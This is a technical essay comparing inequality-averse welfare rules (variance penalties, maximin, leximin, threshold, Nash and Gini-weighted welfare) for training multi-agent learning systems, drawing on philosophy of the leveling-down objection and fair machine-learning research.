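W = m − λ·V

Here m is the mean return, V is the variance, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Returns of (1, 1) have a mean of 1 and no variance, so W = 1. Returns of (1, 3) have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, so W = 2 − λ. If λ exceeds 1, W is a Strong Egalitarian rule and ranks (1, 1) higher, even though (1, 1) is worse for agent 2 and no better for agent 1.

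Choosing a smaller λ doesn't solve the problem. If agent 1 gets 1 and agent 2 gets 1 + x, then W = 1 + x/2 − λx²/4, which falls below 1 when x exceeds 2/λ. With λ = 0.01, leveling down scores higher whenever the gap is above 200. Counting returns in cents instead of dollars has the same effect as making λ a hundred times larger.

Training can lower an agent's return even when W ranks full leveling down below the original outcome. A small increase in agent i's return changes W in proportion to 1 − 2λ(Uᵢ − m), which is negative for any agent more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. With λ = 0.75, W ranks (1, 3) above (1, 1), but ranks (1, 2.33) above both. Starting from (1, 3), an algorithm that follows the slope of W will therefore lower agent 2's return to 2.33 if it can, without helping agent 1.

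The penalty can also favor an outcome that is worse for everyone. *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* (O'Neill, 2008) compares a society with half its members at 100 and half at 150 with one where everyone is at 99. The first has a mean of 125 and a variance of 625, so W ranks the second higher if λ exceeds about 0.042.

Some inequality penalties are safer. With two agents, a designer could subtract λ times half the gap between the returns. If L₁ is the lower return and L₂ the higher, the score is

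(1 + λ)/2 · L₁ + (1 − λ)/2 · L₂.

For λ between 0 and 1, this is Gini-weighted welfare. At λ = 1 it is maximin, and above 1 the higher return has a negative weight, so leveling down raises the score. The same formula can thus be both an inequality penalty and a welfare function. The important test is whether raising any agent's return, with the others fixed, always raises the score.

Rankings alone can't always show whether Parfit's objection applies, because it also concerns the reasons behind them. With λ = 0.5, one designer may think of this formula as the average return minus a penalty for unfairness, and regard the smaller gap as one good thing about leveling down. Another may think of it as giving the lower return three times the weight of the higher, and see nothing good in leveling down. Both will rank every pair of joint policies the same way, but Parfit's objection applies only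 to the first designer's reasons. For choosing a joint policy, a rule has a more serious fault if it ranks the leveled-down outcome higher overall.

In a large group, avoiding the leveling-down objection can leave an inequality penalty with very little weight. Gustafsson (2020) argues for a similar conclusion in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, where the badness of inequality is the sum of individuals' complaints. Suppose each agent's complaint is its shortfall from the best-off agent, and the designer subtracts λ times the sum of the complaints from the total return. If one of 100 equal agents gains 1, the total rises by 1, but the other 99 agents now each have a complaint of 1. The score rises only if λ is below 1/99. With λ that small, giving a unit to an agent below the top adds at most about 1.01 to the score, however badly off the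 agent is.

### Maximin is indifferent, leximin is not

The two examples separate the rules as follows.

| Rule | (1, 1) or (1, 3) | (99, 99) or (100, 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minus λ × variance | (1, 1) if λ > 1 | (99, 99) if λ > 0.042 |
| Mean minus λ × half the gap | (1, 1) if λ > 1 | (99, 99) if λ > 1.04 |
| Maximin | Tie | (100, 150) |
| Leximin | (1, 3) | (100, 150) |
| Sum, prioritarian, Nash (fallback zero) | (1, 3) | (100, 150) |

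Maximin never prefers leveling down, because lowering the returns of better-off agents can't raise the lowest return. But it ranks (1, 3) and (1, 1) equally, so a learning algorithm has no reason to choose (1, 3). Adding a small weight on the total, as Zhang and Shah do, breaks the tie. But with a weight of 0.01, a combined gain of more than 101 to other agents outweighs a loss of 1 to the worst off.

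Rawls's principle can be read in more than one way. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, notes that critics fault it for forbidding gains to the better off that don't help the worse off. If the principle requires every inequality to help the least advantaged, it rules out (1, 3). If it is maximin, the two outcomes tie. Rawls also considered a version equivalent to leximin, which picks (1, 3), but he thought it would rarely matter because a society could usually turn large gains for the better off into some benefit for the worst off. That assumption may be reasonable in an economy with taxes, but not in a simulated environment where agents can't transfer anything.

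Leximin rejects leveling down because it satisfies strong Pareto, so Parfit's objection doesn't apply to it. The difficulty with leximin is that it accepts any loss to better-off agents, however large, for a small gain to the worst off. For example, it ranks (2, 3) above (1, 100). This isn't leveling down, since agent 1 gains, but anyone who finds leveling down absurd is unlikely to find this much more acceptable.

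### In defense of equality

Temkin accepts the implication that Parfit finds hard to believe, that leveling down improves an outcome in one way, because he thinks undeserved inequality is unfair and therefore bad. Equality is only one ideal among several, so this doesn't mean anyone should level down. He traces the objection's appeal to a principle he calls the Slogan: one situation can't be worse than another if there is no one for whom it is worse. The Slogan is hard to accept when our choices determine who will exist, because we can bring about a worse future without making any particular person worse off than they would otherwise have been. It also conflicts with the idea that people should fare as well as they deserve, whether or not this benefits anyone.

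Temkin's case against the Slogan is strong, but it doesn't settle whether the leveling-down objection succeeds, because Parfit finds the objection more plausible than the Slogan and doesn't rely on the Slogan. Temkin's pluralism also doesn't justify a fixed variance penalty. He observes that many people would prefer, all things considered, a population split between levels of 2,000 and 1,000 to one split between 20 and 10, even though the gap is a hundred times larger. W ranks the poorer population higher if λ is above about 0.006.

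O'Neill defends equality on the grounds that inequality harms relations between people: it creates stigmatizing differences in status, gives some people power over others, damages self-respect and encourages servility. If half a population is at 100 and half at 150, moving everyone to 99 might end a class system, and O'Neill thinks that could be worthwhile even if everyone is worse off on balance. He accepts the leveling-down objection only where leveling down has no such benefit, as when a society with classes at 150 and 100 becomes one where everyone is at 75 and two groups take turns oppressing each other.

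Ingmar Persson argues in *Why Levelling Down could be Worse for Prioritarianism than for Egalitarianism* (2008) that the objection may do more damage to Parfit's alternative, the Priority View. As Temkin presents Persson's reasoning, the Priority View also relies on value that isn't value for anyone. A unit of well-being benefits a poor person and a rich person equally, yet the prioritarian thinks that giving it to the poor person does more good, and this extra good isn't good for either of them. Anyone who rejects equality on the ground that all value must be value for someone should therefore reject priority too. But this doesn't show that prioritarian rules prefer leveling down, since their score falls whenever one agent's return falls and no other agent's rises.

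Most of O'Neill's reasons disappear if the parties are programs that feel neither envy nor humiliation. He sees no egalitarian reason to prefer everyone at 145 if neither half of the population knows that the other exists, and equalizing the returns of such programs seems no more valuable. Domination is a partial exception, because it doesn't require feelings. A robot that controls the only bridge can decide where the others go. But the variance of returns is a poor measure of that kind of power, and the designer would do better to limit control of the bridge.

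Temkin's reply doesn't depend on envy or social contact, so it still applies if the returns measure how well things go for the agents themselves. If they don't, no agent is worse off than another, and unequal returns aren't unfair. Parfit's objection also loses its moral force in that case. Replacing (1, 3) with (1, 1) would harm none of the agents, but the grower would still lose two apples, which is reason enough to avoid it. Persson's point concerns the structure of prioritarian value and doesn't depend on the agents' psychology.

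### Leveling down in fair machine learning

Designers of software that makes decisions about people often level down without meaning to. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) examines classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as high and low risk of cancer. Many fairness methods require some rate, such as recall (the share of true cases that the classifier finds), to be the same for every group. They then maximize accuracy subject to that requirement.

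This combination encourages leveling down. Changing a classifier's uncertain decisions reduces its accuracy the least. The way to close a gap in recall with the least loss of accuracy is therefore to change uncertain decisions in both groups, which raises recall in one and lowers it in the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier finds 90 of 100 cancers in one group and 70 of 100 in another. Changing ten decisions in each group brings both to 80. But if the designer can adjust the groups separately, the classifier could have found 90 and 80, so ten patients miss an early diagnosis only to make the two rates equal. This would be different if scans were scarce, since a scan withheld from one group could go to the other.

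Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM AI Fairness 360, on standard examples. Both reduced the gap between groups partly by lowering the better-off group's rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite work on computer vision in which most fairness methods reduced average recall for every group. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) also identifies fairness constraints that make certain subgroups significantly worse off. Researchers often publish only the gap, which hides which groups lost. Fairness constraints can also harm learning agents. In the server experiment described earlier, adding a limit on unequal outcomes to WQMIX halved the lowest utility, so anyone who reports dispersion should also report each agent's return.

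Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that leveling down is sometimes a justified tactic. When a lawsuit challenged same-sex marriage in Oregon, Benton County stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone until the state resolved the question. Many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. Both policies treated everyone alike but expressed very different attitudes. Lowering a robot's return expresses nothing to other robots, so this justification applies only where people will notice and respond.

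### A floor instead of a penalty

Instead of parity, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach at least a certain recall, precision or rate of favorable decisions. Lowering a better-off group's rate does not help satisfy such a constraint. In their demonstration on a standard income dataset, raising the minimum rate of favorable decisions increased the lower group's rate until it matched the other group's, after which both rose together. At the same level of equality, accuracy was typically lower than with a parity constraint. They plotted results for the training data to avoid the noise that test data would have added, so the demonstration illustrates the mechanism better than it predicts performance on new cases. The choice of rate also matters, since a classifier can meet a minimum rate of positive cancer predictions by raising more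 false alarms.

With learning agents, the designer can maximize the total return subject to a minimum return, or floor, for each agent. Among the joint policies A = (12, 9, 1), B = (7, 7, 4) and C = (5, 5, 5), a floor of 1 selects A, a floor of 4 selects B and a floor of 5 selects C. No policy meets a floor of 6, so the designer would need a fallback rule, such as maximin. Unlike leximin, a floor doesn't require unlimited sacrifices for agents that already have enough, but it does require them for agents just below the floor. With a floor of 4, an agent at 3.99 must get another 0.01 however much the others lose, while an agent at 4.01 gets no priority.

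Adding a floor to a variance penalty protects the worst off but doesn't prevent leveling down. With a floor of 1 and λ above 1, (1, 1) still ranks above (1, 3). *Inequality, injustice and levelling down* (Christiano and Braynen, 2008) defends a principle of equality that favors states in which everyone is better off over states in which everyone is worse off. A designer can apply a stricter version of this idea by discarding every joint policy that another available policy Pareto-dominates, then using the penalty to choose among the rest. This works for a handful of finished policies, but during training the algorithm usually can't identify which policies are dominated, and the penalty may already be lowering returns. A Gini-weighted rule with positive weights that fall at every rank avoids this problem because it favors equality but still rewards an increase in any agent's return.

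## How one poorly performing agent can decide the outcome

Leximin accepts losses to better-off agents for a small gain to the worst-off one, and the total loss can grow with the size of the group. Suppose ten robots pick apples and one of them has a damaged wheel. Under a joint policy called Harvest, the nine healthy robots earn 10 each and the damaged one earns 1. Under another, called Rescue, the healthy robots spend most of the day towing the damaged one from tree to tree. The damaged robot earns 1.1 and the healthy ones earn 1.2 each. Maximin and leximin both rank Rescue higher, although the total falls from 91 to 11.9. Together, the healthy robots lose 792 units of return for each unit the damaged robot gains.

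Most of the alternatives rank Harvest higher. With a fallback of zero, the Nash product is a billion under Harvest and about 5.7 under Rescue. A power mean favors Rescue only if its exponent is below about −13.8, and a Gini-weighted rule does so only if the lowest return receives nearly 99% of the total weight.

Kenneth Arrow raised this objection to Rawls in 1973. He imagined medical treatments that barely keep some people alive, with little enjoyment of life, and cost so much that everyone else becomes poor. Maximin seems to require these treatments. In 1975, Harsanyi gave the example of a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia: one who is otherwise healthy, and one who has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the doctor must give the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off.

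Rawls replied that he never meant the principle for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi found it implausible that basic moral principles should change with the number of people involved. Either way, Rawls's reply doesn't help a designer who wants to apply maximin to ten robots, because that is a small-scale decision too. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, think Rawls's principle can plausibly extend to distribution in general, particularly if combined with a concern for efficiency. They want to give priority to those in greatest need, "but not at unlimited cost".

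### Training on the lowest return

Even a designer who accepts this drawback may find maximin hard to train on. The maximin score changes only when the lowest return changes, so under Harvest, the rewards of the nine healthy robots do not affect the next update as long as the damaged robot stays the worst off.

Which agent is worst off can also switch back and forth. Suppose two agents get (4, 1) under one joint policy and (1, 4) under another. Starting from (4, 1), the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise agent 2's payoff. If it overshoots and reaches (1, 4), it adjusts the policy to raise agent 1's payoff instead, and it may alternate like this indefinitely.

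Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) deal with this in *Lexicographically Fair Learning* by treating training as a game. They study models that make predictions about people, and they apply leximin to the error rates of demographic groups, starting with the highest. In each round, a learner adjusts the model, and an auditor puts all the weight on the set of groups whose errors exceed the current limits by the most. The fairness guarantee covers the average of the learner's models from all rounds, not the final model. In the two-agent example, drawing one of the two joint policies at random before each episode gives each agent 2.5 on average, whereas keeping only the last policy leaves one agent with 1. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks instead generally wouldn't average their returns.

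Estimates of the lowest return are also too low on average. Suppose ten agents have the same true return, and the designer estimates each return from a batch of episodes, with independent and normally distributed errors. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the ten is the one with the most negative error, and on average it is about 1.54 standard deviations below the true return. The gap is 0.56 standard deviations with two agents and 2.51 with a hundred. Running four times as many episodes halves the standard deviation of the estimates and so halves the bias. The sum of the estimates has no such bias, because positive and negative errors cancel on average.

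The downward bias in the lowest estimate is largest when the agents are equal, so it works against the outcomes that maximin should favor. Suppose ten agents get 10 each under one joint policy, while under another, one agent gets 9 and the rest get 20. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate averages about 8.5 in the equal case and 9 in the unequal one. A designer who compares these estimates will choose the unequal policy more often than not, although its true minimum is lower. The designer can remove the downward bias by using half of the episodes to find the worst-off agent and the other half to estimate its return, but this estimate runs too high whenever the first half identifies the wrong agent.

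Another obstacle is that under maximin, as under the Nash product, the best action can depend on what each agent has already received. Matsui's *A Study of Joint Policies Considering Bottlenecks and Fairness* tries to allow for this in a leximin-style learning algorithm for four hunters chasing a target on a grid. The algorithm stores a separate cost for each hunter and adds the cost of the current step before comparing them. When the target moves predictably, learning converges, though not necessarily to the best joint policy. In most settings with random moves, according to Matsui, it doesn't converge.

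### Small errors that change the answer

Leximin can also be unstable, as Diana and colleagues show with an example of three groups and two classifiers. A designer can use either classifier or pick between them at random for each case, which mixes their error rates. Here α is any small positive number.

| Classifier | Group 1 error | Group 2 error | Group 3 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
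| h₂ | 0.5 + 2α | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half h₁, half h₂ | 0.5 + α | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only h₁ achieves the lowest possible value for the highest error, 0.5, so it is the leximin solution, with sorted errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the designer slightly overestimates the worst group's best achievable error as 0.5 + α, mixtures with up to half of h₂ become acceptable. The next stage minimizes the second-highest error, so it selects the even mixture, which lowers that error from 0.5 to 0.25. Group 3's error then rises from 0 to 0.25, however small the mistake about group 1 is.

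The even mixture isn't obviously worse. Its errors add up to almost the same total, and many people would find it fairer. But a designer can't guarantee that a model that is exactly leximin on the training data will have errors similar to those of the model that would be exactly leximin for the whole population.

Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, study how far such errors can spread. The usual method of finding a leximin solution maximizes the lowest return, then the second-lowest without reducing the lowest, and so on. This works if each stage is exact, but if the stages are only approximate, the result can be far from the true optimum. The outcomes in the example from Diana and colleagues change with α, whereas Abernethy and colleagues construct a single set of outcomes for which the method can fail at every positive tolerance. With ten agents, the leximin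 optimum gives nine agents 0 and the tenth 1. For every small ε, another available outcome gives one agent −ε/2, eight agents ε/4 and the tenth 1/2. An algorithm that tolerates a tiny shortfall in the lowest return selects an outcome of this kind because the next eight returns are slightly higher. As a result, the tenth agent loses half its return.

They prove that this can't happen if the available outcomes form a convex polytope, the set of all mixtures of some finite list of outcomes. Other convex sets can be unstable. Learning agents in a finite environment meet the polytope condition if a shared random draw can select their whole joint policy, but may not if they randomize separately.

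Stability in this sense only means that some small enough tolerance works. The mixtures of h₁ and h₂ form a polytope, yet an inaccuracy of s in the highest group error can raise the third-highest by s/(4α), up to 0.25. If α is 0.0001, keeping that increase below 0.01 requires measuring the highest group error to within 0.000004. With an error rate near one half, it would take about 16 billion cases from the worst-off group to make the standard error that small.

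### Tolerating small differences

Because an exact leximin optimum often can't be found, several researchers have tried to define an approximate version. Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023), in *Leximin Approximation*, explain why the obvious definitions fail. Suppose the leximin optimum is (1, 2, 3), the designer accepts an error of 10%, and (0.9, 1000, 1000) is also available. One definition requires an outcome to reach 90% of the optimum at each rank. It accepts (0.9, 1.8, 2.7), even though (0.9, 1000, 1000) has the same lowest return and far higher second and third returns. Another definition requires an outcome to reach 90% of the best value available at each rank, given the slack allowed at lower ranks. Since the second-lowest return can be 1000 when the lowest is allowed to fall to 0.9, this definition requires a second-lowest return of at least 900, which excludes the exact optimum.

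Hartman and colleagues reject an outcome only if another is substantially better at one rank and at least as good at every lower rank. With a 10% tolerance, "substantially better" means more than 1/0.9 times as high. Among the outcomes (0.9, 1.8, 2.7), (1, 2, 3) and (0.9, 1000, 1000), this rules out only the first. They also give an algorithm whose accuracy doesn't decline as the number of agents grows. If the algorithm gets at least 90% of the best value at each stage, the final outcome meets their definition with an 11% tolerance. Abernethy and colleagues explain that this result doesn't contradict the instability theorem, because the two papers mean different things by "close". An outcome can satisfy Hartman and colleagues' definition and still be far from the leximin optimum.

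Diana and colleagues use a similarly permissive definition, which accepts a model if some set of small errors, one at each stage, would explain choosing it. Both h₁ and the even mixture pass. This permissiveness lets them prove that a model that is approximately leximin on enough training data from each group is very likely to be approximately leximin for the population.

These definitions tolerate errors, but they still accept Rescue, so they don't prevent a small gain for the worst-off agent from outweighing large losses to others. Henzinger, Peale and colleagues (2022), in *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection*, propose a version that deliberately ignores small differences. At each rank, it keeps every outcome within ε of the best one still under consideration. With ε = 0.2, Harvest and Rescue both remain after the first comparison, because their lowest returns are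 1 and 1.1. Their second-lowest returns are 10 and 1.2, so Rescue is eliminated.

The drawback is that the worst-off agent can lose up to ε so that others gain, and the exact leximin outcome may no longer be acceptable. The choice can also depend on options that are not selected. Suppose two agents can get returns of (0.03, 0.50), (0.02, 0.54), (0.01, 0.58) or (0, 0.62), and ε is 0.02. The method selects (0.01, 0.58). If (0.03, 0.50) becomes unavailable, the best lowest return falls to 0.02, so (0, 0.62) passes the first stage and is selected in the second.

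Comparing outcomes in pairs doesn't avoid the problem. A designer might let one outcome beat another if some agent gains more than 0.02 and no worse-off agent loses more than 0.02. Each outcome on the list then beats the one before it, but the first beats the last because it gives the worst-off agent 0.03 more. Henzinger and colleagues use a case like this to show that there may be no outcome that satisfies the pairwise definition. A training procedure that relied on this definition could cycle through the list, taking a little from the worst-off agent at each step before returning to the first outcome.

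### Smoothing the minimum

Instead of maximizing the lowest return directly, a designer can minimize

exp(−c·U₁) + … + exp(−c·Uₙ).

When c is large, the lowest return dominates this sum. The rule is prioritarian, with g(U) = −exp(−c·U). Unlike maximin, it uses every agent's rewards for training, weighted in proportion to exp(−c·Uᵢ). Under Harvest, the damaged robot's return has about 2.5 times the weight of each healthy robot's when c is 0.1, and about 8,100 times the weight when c is 1. Rescue scores better than Harvest only when c is above about 12.6, so a moderate c avoids the largest losses to the healthy robots.

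A moderate c also gives up some of leximin's protection. Abernethy and colleagues prove that the two lowest returns are at most about log(n)/c below their leximin values, which is 0.23 for ten agents and c = 10. The higher ranks have no such guarantee. Suppose three agents can choose any mixture of (ε, ε, 1) and (0, 2/3, 2/3). Leximin picks (ε, ε, 1) for any positive ε, but if ε is tiny, the smoothed rule stays close to (0, 2/3, 2/3) until c is very large. Anyone who isn't committed to leximin will probably prefer the smoothed rule's choice. If the set of outcomes is unstable, however, the smoothed rule may not approach the leximin optimum no matter how large c becomes.

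An exponential g isn't scale-invariant, so c also has to suit the unit of return. With c = 0.2, the rule favors Harvest if the returns are in dollars and Rescue if they are in cents.

### Leaving out an agent that nobody can help

If a designer drops the damaged robot from the welfare function, maximin over the nine healthy robots picks Harvest. But it would also favor a policy that took the damaged robot's battery if the healthy robots each gained 0.01. A safer approach is to guarantee the damaged robot its return of 1 and apply leximin to the others.

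Leximin already copes with an agent that nobody can help, because every joint policy then ties on the lowest return and leximin compares the next lowest. Hartman and colleagues describe a common algorithm for leximin. It finds agents that can't get more unless others fall below the level already secured, fixes their returns, and continues with the remaining agents. This test is sensitive to small errors. If two agents share one unit and the algorithm finds a guaranteed level of 0.49 instead of 0.5, either agent could still get 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49, so the algorithm fixes neither return and may never stop.

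The harder case is an agent that others can help only a little, and only by giving up much of their own return. A designer who leaves it out of the welfare function has to decide how small the possible improvement must be to justify exclusion. Early in training, an agent may seem beyond help only because the others haven't yet learned how to help it. If the agent works for someone, excluding it also excludes that person. The designer must also make sure that the low return is genuine, since an owner might have an agent do badly on purpose to attract help.

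A similar agent can do even more damage under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives every agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Chen and Hooker describe a case in which one agent can gain only if nobody else does. The only fraction they can all receive is zero, so the rule leaves every agent at its fallback return. If the agents can use a shared coin toss to choose between helping that agent and helping the others, every agent can gain on average.

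### Favoring the worst off up to a threshold

Hooker and Williams proposed a rule in 2012 that limits the sacrifice more directly. The designer chooses a threshold Δ, in the same units as the returns. The rule adds up the returns, but it counts every agent within Δ of the lowest return as if it had only the lowest return. A constant keeps the score from jumping when an agent crosses the threshold:

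W = (n − 1)·Δ + n·L₁ + Σ max(0, Uᵢ − L₁ − Δ)

With Δ = 0, this function is the utilitarian sum, and with a large enough Δ it ranks outcomes as maximin does. If Δ is 3, Harvest scores 91 and Rescue scores 38. Rescue ranks higher only if Δ is above about 8.9. Chen and Hooker like that Δ has a practical meaning, unlike the exponent of a power mean. For example, a designer who sets Δ to 3 counts a robot as disadvantaged if its return is within three apples of the lowest.

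Oddly, the threshold removes all priority from an agent that falls far enough behind the rest. With Δ = 3 and nine robots at 3.5, raising the damaged robot from 1 to 2 adds 10 to the score. If the nine are at 10, the same gain adds only 1, as it would for any other robot. The rationale is that closing a large gap would require too much sacrifice from the others, but the gap may have arisen only because they never tried to help, and helping might require little of them.

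Like maximin, the rule does not penalize waste below the threshold. With Δ = 3, (0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 3) both score 6. Chen and Hooker fix this by maximizing a series of functions. The first is the original score, which settles the lowest return. The second gives extra weight to the next-lowest return, and the series continues until it reaches an agent outside the threshold. On two planning problems, one in health care and one in emergency shelter, this took at most 18 seconds for each value of Δ. Those problems had known constraints and payoffs, whereas learning agents would have to estimate the returns at each stage, and errors at one stage could affect the next.

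The threshold rule can also violate the transfer principle when there are three or more agents. Take Δ = 3 and returns of (0, 2, 5), which score 8. Moving one unit from the third agent to the second gives (0, 3, 4), which scores 7. The third agent's loss counts in full because it is above the threshold, while the second agent's gain isn't counted because it is below. If the two lower agents share the unit equally, the returns are (0.5, 2.5, 4) and the score stays at 8. Chen and Hooker prove that the score never falls when everyone above some level gives up the same amount and the total is split equally among everyone below a lower level. They doubt that the rule needs to satisfy the full transfer principle, since it isn't meant to measure equality. But a designer who chose the rule to protect disadvantaged agents has reason to worry, because the second agent is one of them and the transfer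 to it lowered the score.

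## Prioritarian, Nash and Gini-weighted welfare

A designer who rejects Rescue may still want a unit of return to count for more when it goes to a badly off agent. The extra weight can depend on how low the agent's return is, as in prioritarian welfare, or on how many agents are doing better, as in Gini-weighted welfare. Nash welfare is a prioritarian rule, because the product of returns ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum of their logarithms.

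### Weights that depend on the return

The most common prioritarian rules raise each return to a power. If we write the exponent as 1 − α, the score is

U₁^(1−α)/(1−α) + … + Uₙ^(1−α)/(1−α),

or ln U₁ + … + ln Uₙ when α is 1. The number α measures inequality aversion. It is 0 for the utilitarian sum and 1 for Nash welfare with a fallback of zero, and the rule approaches maximin as α grows.

A small increase in agent i's return raises the score by 1/Uᵢ^α per unit. If one agent has k times the return of another, an extra unit counts k^α times as much for the poorer one. Under A = (12, 9, 1), Nash welfare gives the third agent 12 times the weight of the first. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) trains agents using a weighted sum of their advantages (how much better an action is for an agent than its current average), in which an agent's weight falls as its expected return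 rises. For any finite α, every agent keeps some weight, whereas maximin gives weight only to the worst off.

In the running example, A ranks first if α is below about 0.61, B = (7, 7, 4) if α is between 0.61 and 5.1, and C = (5, 5, 5) if α is higher. A therefore ranks first with square roots (α = 0.5), and B ranks first with logarithms (α = 1). C ranks first only when the exponent is below about −4.1.

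A designer can see what a value of α implies by computing the equally distributed equivalent, which is the return that, if every agent got it, would be as good as the actual outcome. For this family, it is the power mean of the agents' returns. Under Nash welfare, A is as good as every agent getting 4.76, although its average is 7.33. The designer would therefore give up to 35% of A's average return to make the agents equal. The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed this share as a measure of inequality in 1970.

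| α | First choice | Cost of inequality in A | Cost of inequality in B | Share of a transfer that must arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | A | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | A | 16% | 2% | 76% |
| 1 (Nash) | B | 35% | 3% | 57% |
| 2 | B | 66% | 7% | 33% |
| 6 | C | 83% | 19% | 3% |

The last column gives the smallest share of a small transfer, made under B from an agent with 7 to the agent with 4, that must arrive for the score not to fall. At the point where C overtakes B, that share is about 6%. Someone who would not accept losing 94% of a transfer between those two agents should not choose C on prioritarian grounds, at least within this family.

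The equally distributed equivalent is in the same units as the returns, which matters when a designer adds it to another quantity. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) considers a platform that weighs its own revenue against the welfare of its taxi drivers. Suppose one policy gives two drivers 100 each and the platform nothing, while another gives the drivers 50 each and the platform 10. If the platform adds the drivers' geometric mean to its revenue, the totals are 100 and 60. If it adds the sum of their logarithms, the totals are 9.2 and 17.8. The geometric mean and the sum of logarithms always rank the drivers' returns the same way, but adding revenue to them ranks these two policies in opposite orders. Tu and colleagues therefore require that a fairness measure equal c whenever every driver gets c.

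### Weights that depend on rank

The general rank-based rule comes from Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*. It leaves the designer to choose one weight for each rank. Araar and Duclos (2001), in *An Atkinson-Gini Family of Social Evaluation Functions*, use a version with a single parameter ρ, which is at least 1. Counting from the best-off agent down, the agent in position i gets the weight

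(i^ρ − (i−1)^ρ) / n^ρ.

With three agents and ρ = 2, the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, with the largest on the lowest return. When ρ is a whole number, the score is the expected lowest return among ρ agents picked at random, allowing repeats. Setting ρ = 1 gives the ordinary average, and the score approaches the minimum as ρ grows.

With ρ = 2, A scores 4.89, B scores 5.33 and C scores 5. These scores are also equally distributed equivalents, since the weights add up to 1. Each score equals the average return multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of income inequality, which is 1/3 for A, 1/9 for B and 0 for C. Subtracting some other convex, symmetric penalties that are zero under equality can lower the score when someone's return rises, although Tu and colleagues claim that this never happens. Variance is one such penalty, and subtracting a large enough multiple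 of it ranks (1, 1) above (1, 3), as shown in the discussion of leveling down.

The Gini-weighted score is closely related to the Lorenz curve, which shows the share of total income that goes to the poorest tenth of a population, the poorest fifth and so on. The generalized Lorenz curve shows amounts instead of shares. For A, the lowest return is 1, the lowest two add up to 10 and all three add up to 22. The corresponding figures are (4, 11, 18) for B and (5, 10, 15) for C. Writing S₁, S₂ and S₃ for these running totals,

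w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ = (w₁ − w₂)·S₁ + (w₂ − w₃)·S₂ + w₃·S₃.

None of the coefficients on the right is negative, so an outcome whose running totals are at least as high as another's at every rank scores at least as high under any Gini weights. The same is true under every prioritarian rule, so the choice among these rules matters only when the curves of running totals cross. They cross for every pair among A, B and C.

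A designer can also make each agent's weight a fixed fraction r of the weight on the next worse-off agent. A then ranks first if r is above 0.6, B if it is between 0.37 and 0.6, and C if it is lower. The rule is the sum at r = 1 and approaches leximin as r approaches zero. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains an agent on the preferences of several teachers, uses r = 1/2 to measure how well the trained agent serves them.

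During training, rank weights jump when two agents change places in the ranking. The first two agents tie at 7 under B. At (7.01, 7, 4), with ρ = 2, the first agent's weight is 1/9 and the second's is 3/9. At (6.99, 7, 4), these weights are reversed. A change of 0.02 in the first agent's return triples its weight, while the logarithm's weights change by less than half a percent. The score is continuous, but its slope changes abruptly at the tie. If the estimated returns are noisy, two nearly equal agents may swap weights from one update to the next.

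The change in slope also tends to keep tied agents tied. Suppose that, starting from B, the first agent could gain 2 small units for each unit the second lost. The second agent would drop in rank and get the larger weight, so the Gini-weighted score would change by 2/9 − 3/9 = −1/9 for each unit lost. The logarithmic score would rise. Under these Gini weights, breaking the tie raises the score only if the gain is more than three times the loss.

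### Levels, gaps and unaffected agents

Moving one unit from the best-off to the worst-off agent under A raises the Gini-weighted score by 4/9, and would do the same if the returns were (1012, 1009, 1001). The transfer raises the Nash product by 83% in the first case and by about a thousandth of a percent in the second. Araar and Duclos cite Elchanan Ben Porath and Itzhak Gilboa, who called this insensitivity to absolute levels "the most salient drawback" of Gini-type measures. The criticism is right if a return of 1 means that a robot can barely function and 1001 means that it is doing well.

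But the insensitivity is an advantage if the zero point is arbitrary, because then nobody can say whether an agent with a return of 1 is badly off. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*, recounts a 1978 theorem about scales whose common zero and unit are both arbitrary. On such scales, the sum and leximin are the only separable rules that satisfy a few mild axioms. A designer who wants a rule between the two must either find a meaningful zero or give up separability, as Weymark did.

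Nash and Gini-weighted welfare also treat small gaps differently. Returns of (10.1, 9.9) have a geometric mean of 9.9995, only 0.0005 below their average of 10. With ρ = 2, the Gini-weighted score is 9.95, a penalty a hundred times as large. For returns of (19.99, 0.01), the geometric mean is only 0.45 and the Gini-weighted score is about 5. Nash welfare mainly guards against returns close to zero, while Gini-weighted welfare also penalizes modest differences among agents that are all doing well. In one ten-taxi simulation that fits this pattern, Tu and colleagues report an average driver return of 72.18, a geometric mean of 72.16 and a Gini-weighted score of 70.64.

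Prioritarian rules satisfy separability because each agent's weight depends only on its own return, while Gini-weighted rules violate it because rank weights depend on everyone's returns. Suppose a fourth agent joins the three in the running example and gets 20 under every joint policy. With ρ = 2, the weights for four agents are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16.

| Fourth agent | A | B | C | First choice |
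|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.89 | 5.33 | 5.00 | B |
| Gets 0 | 2.75 | 3.00 | 2.81 | B |
| Gets 20 | 6.75 | 6.50 | 5.94 | A |

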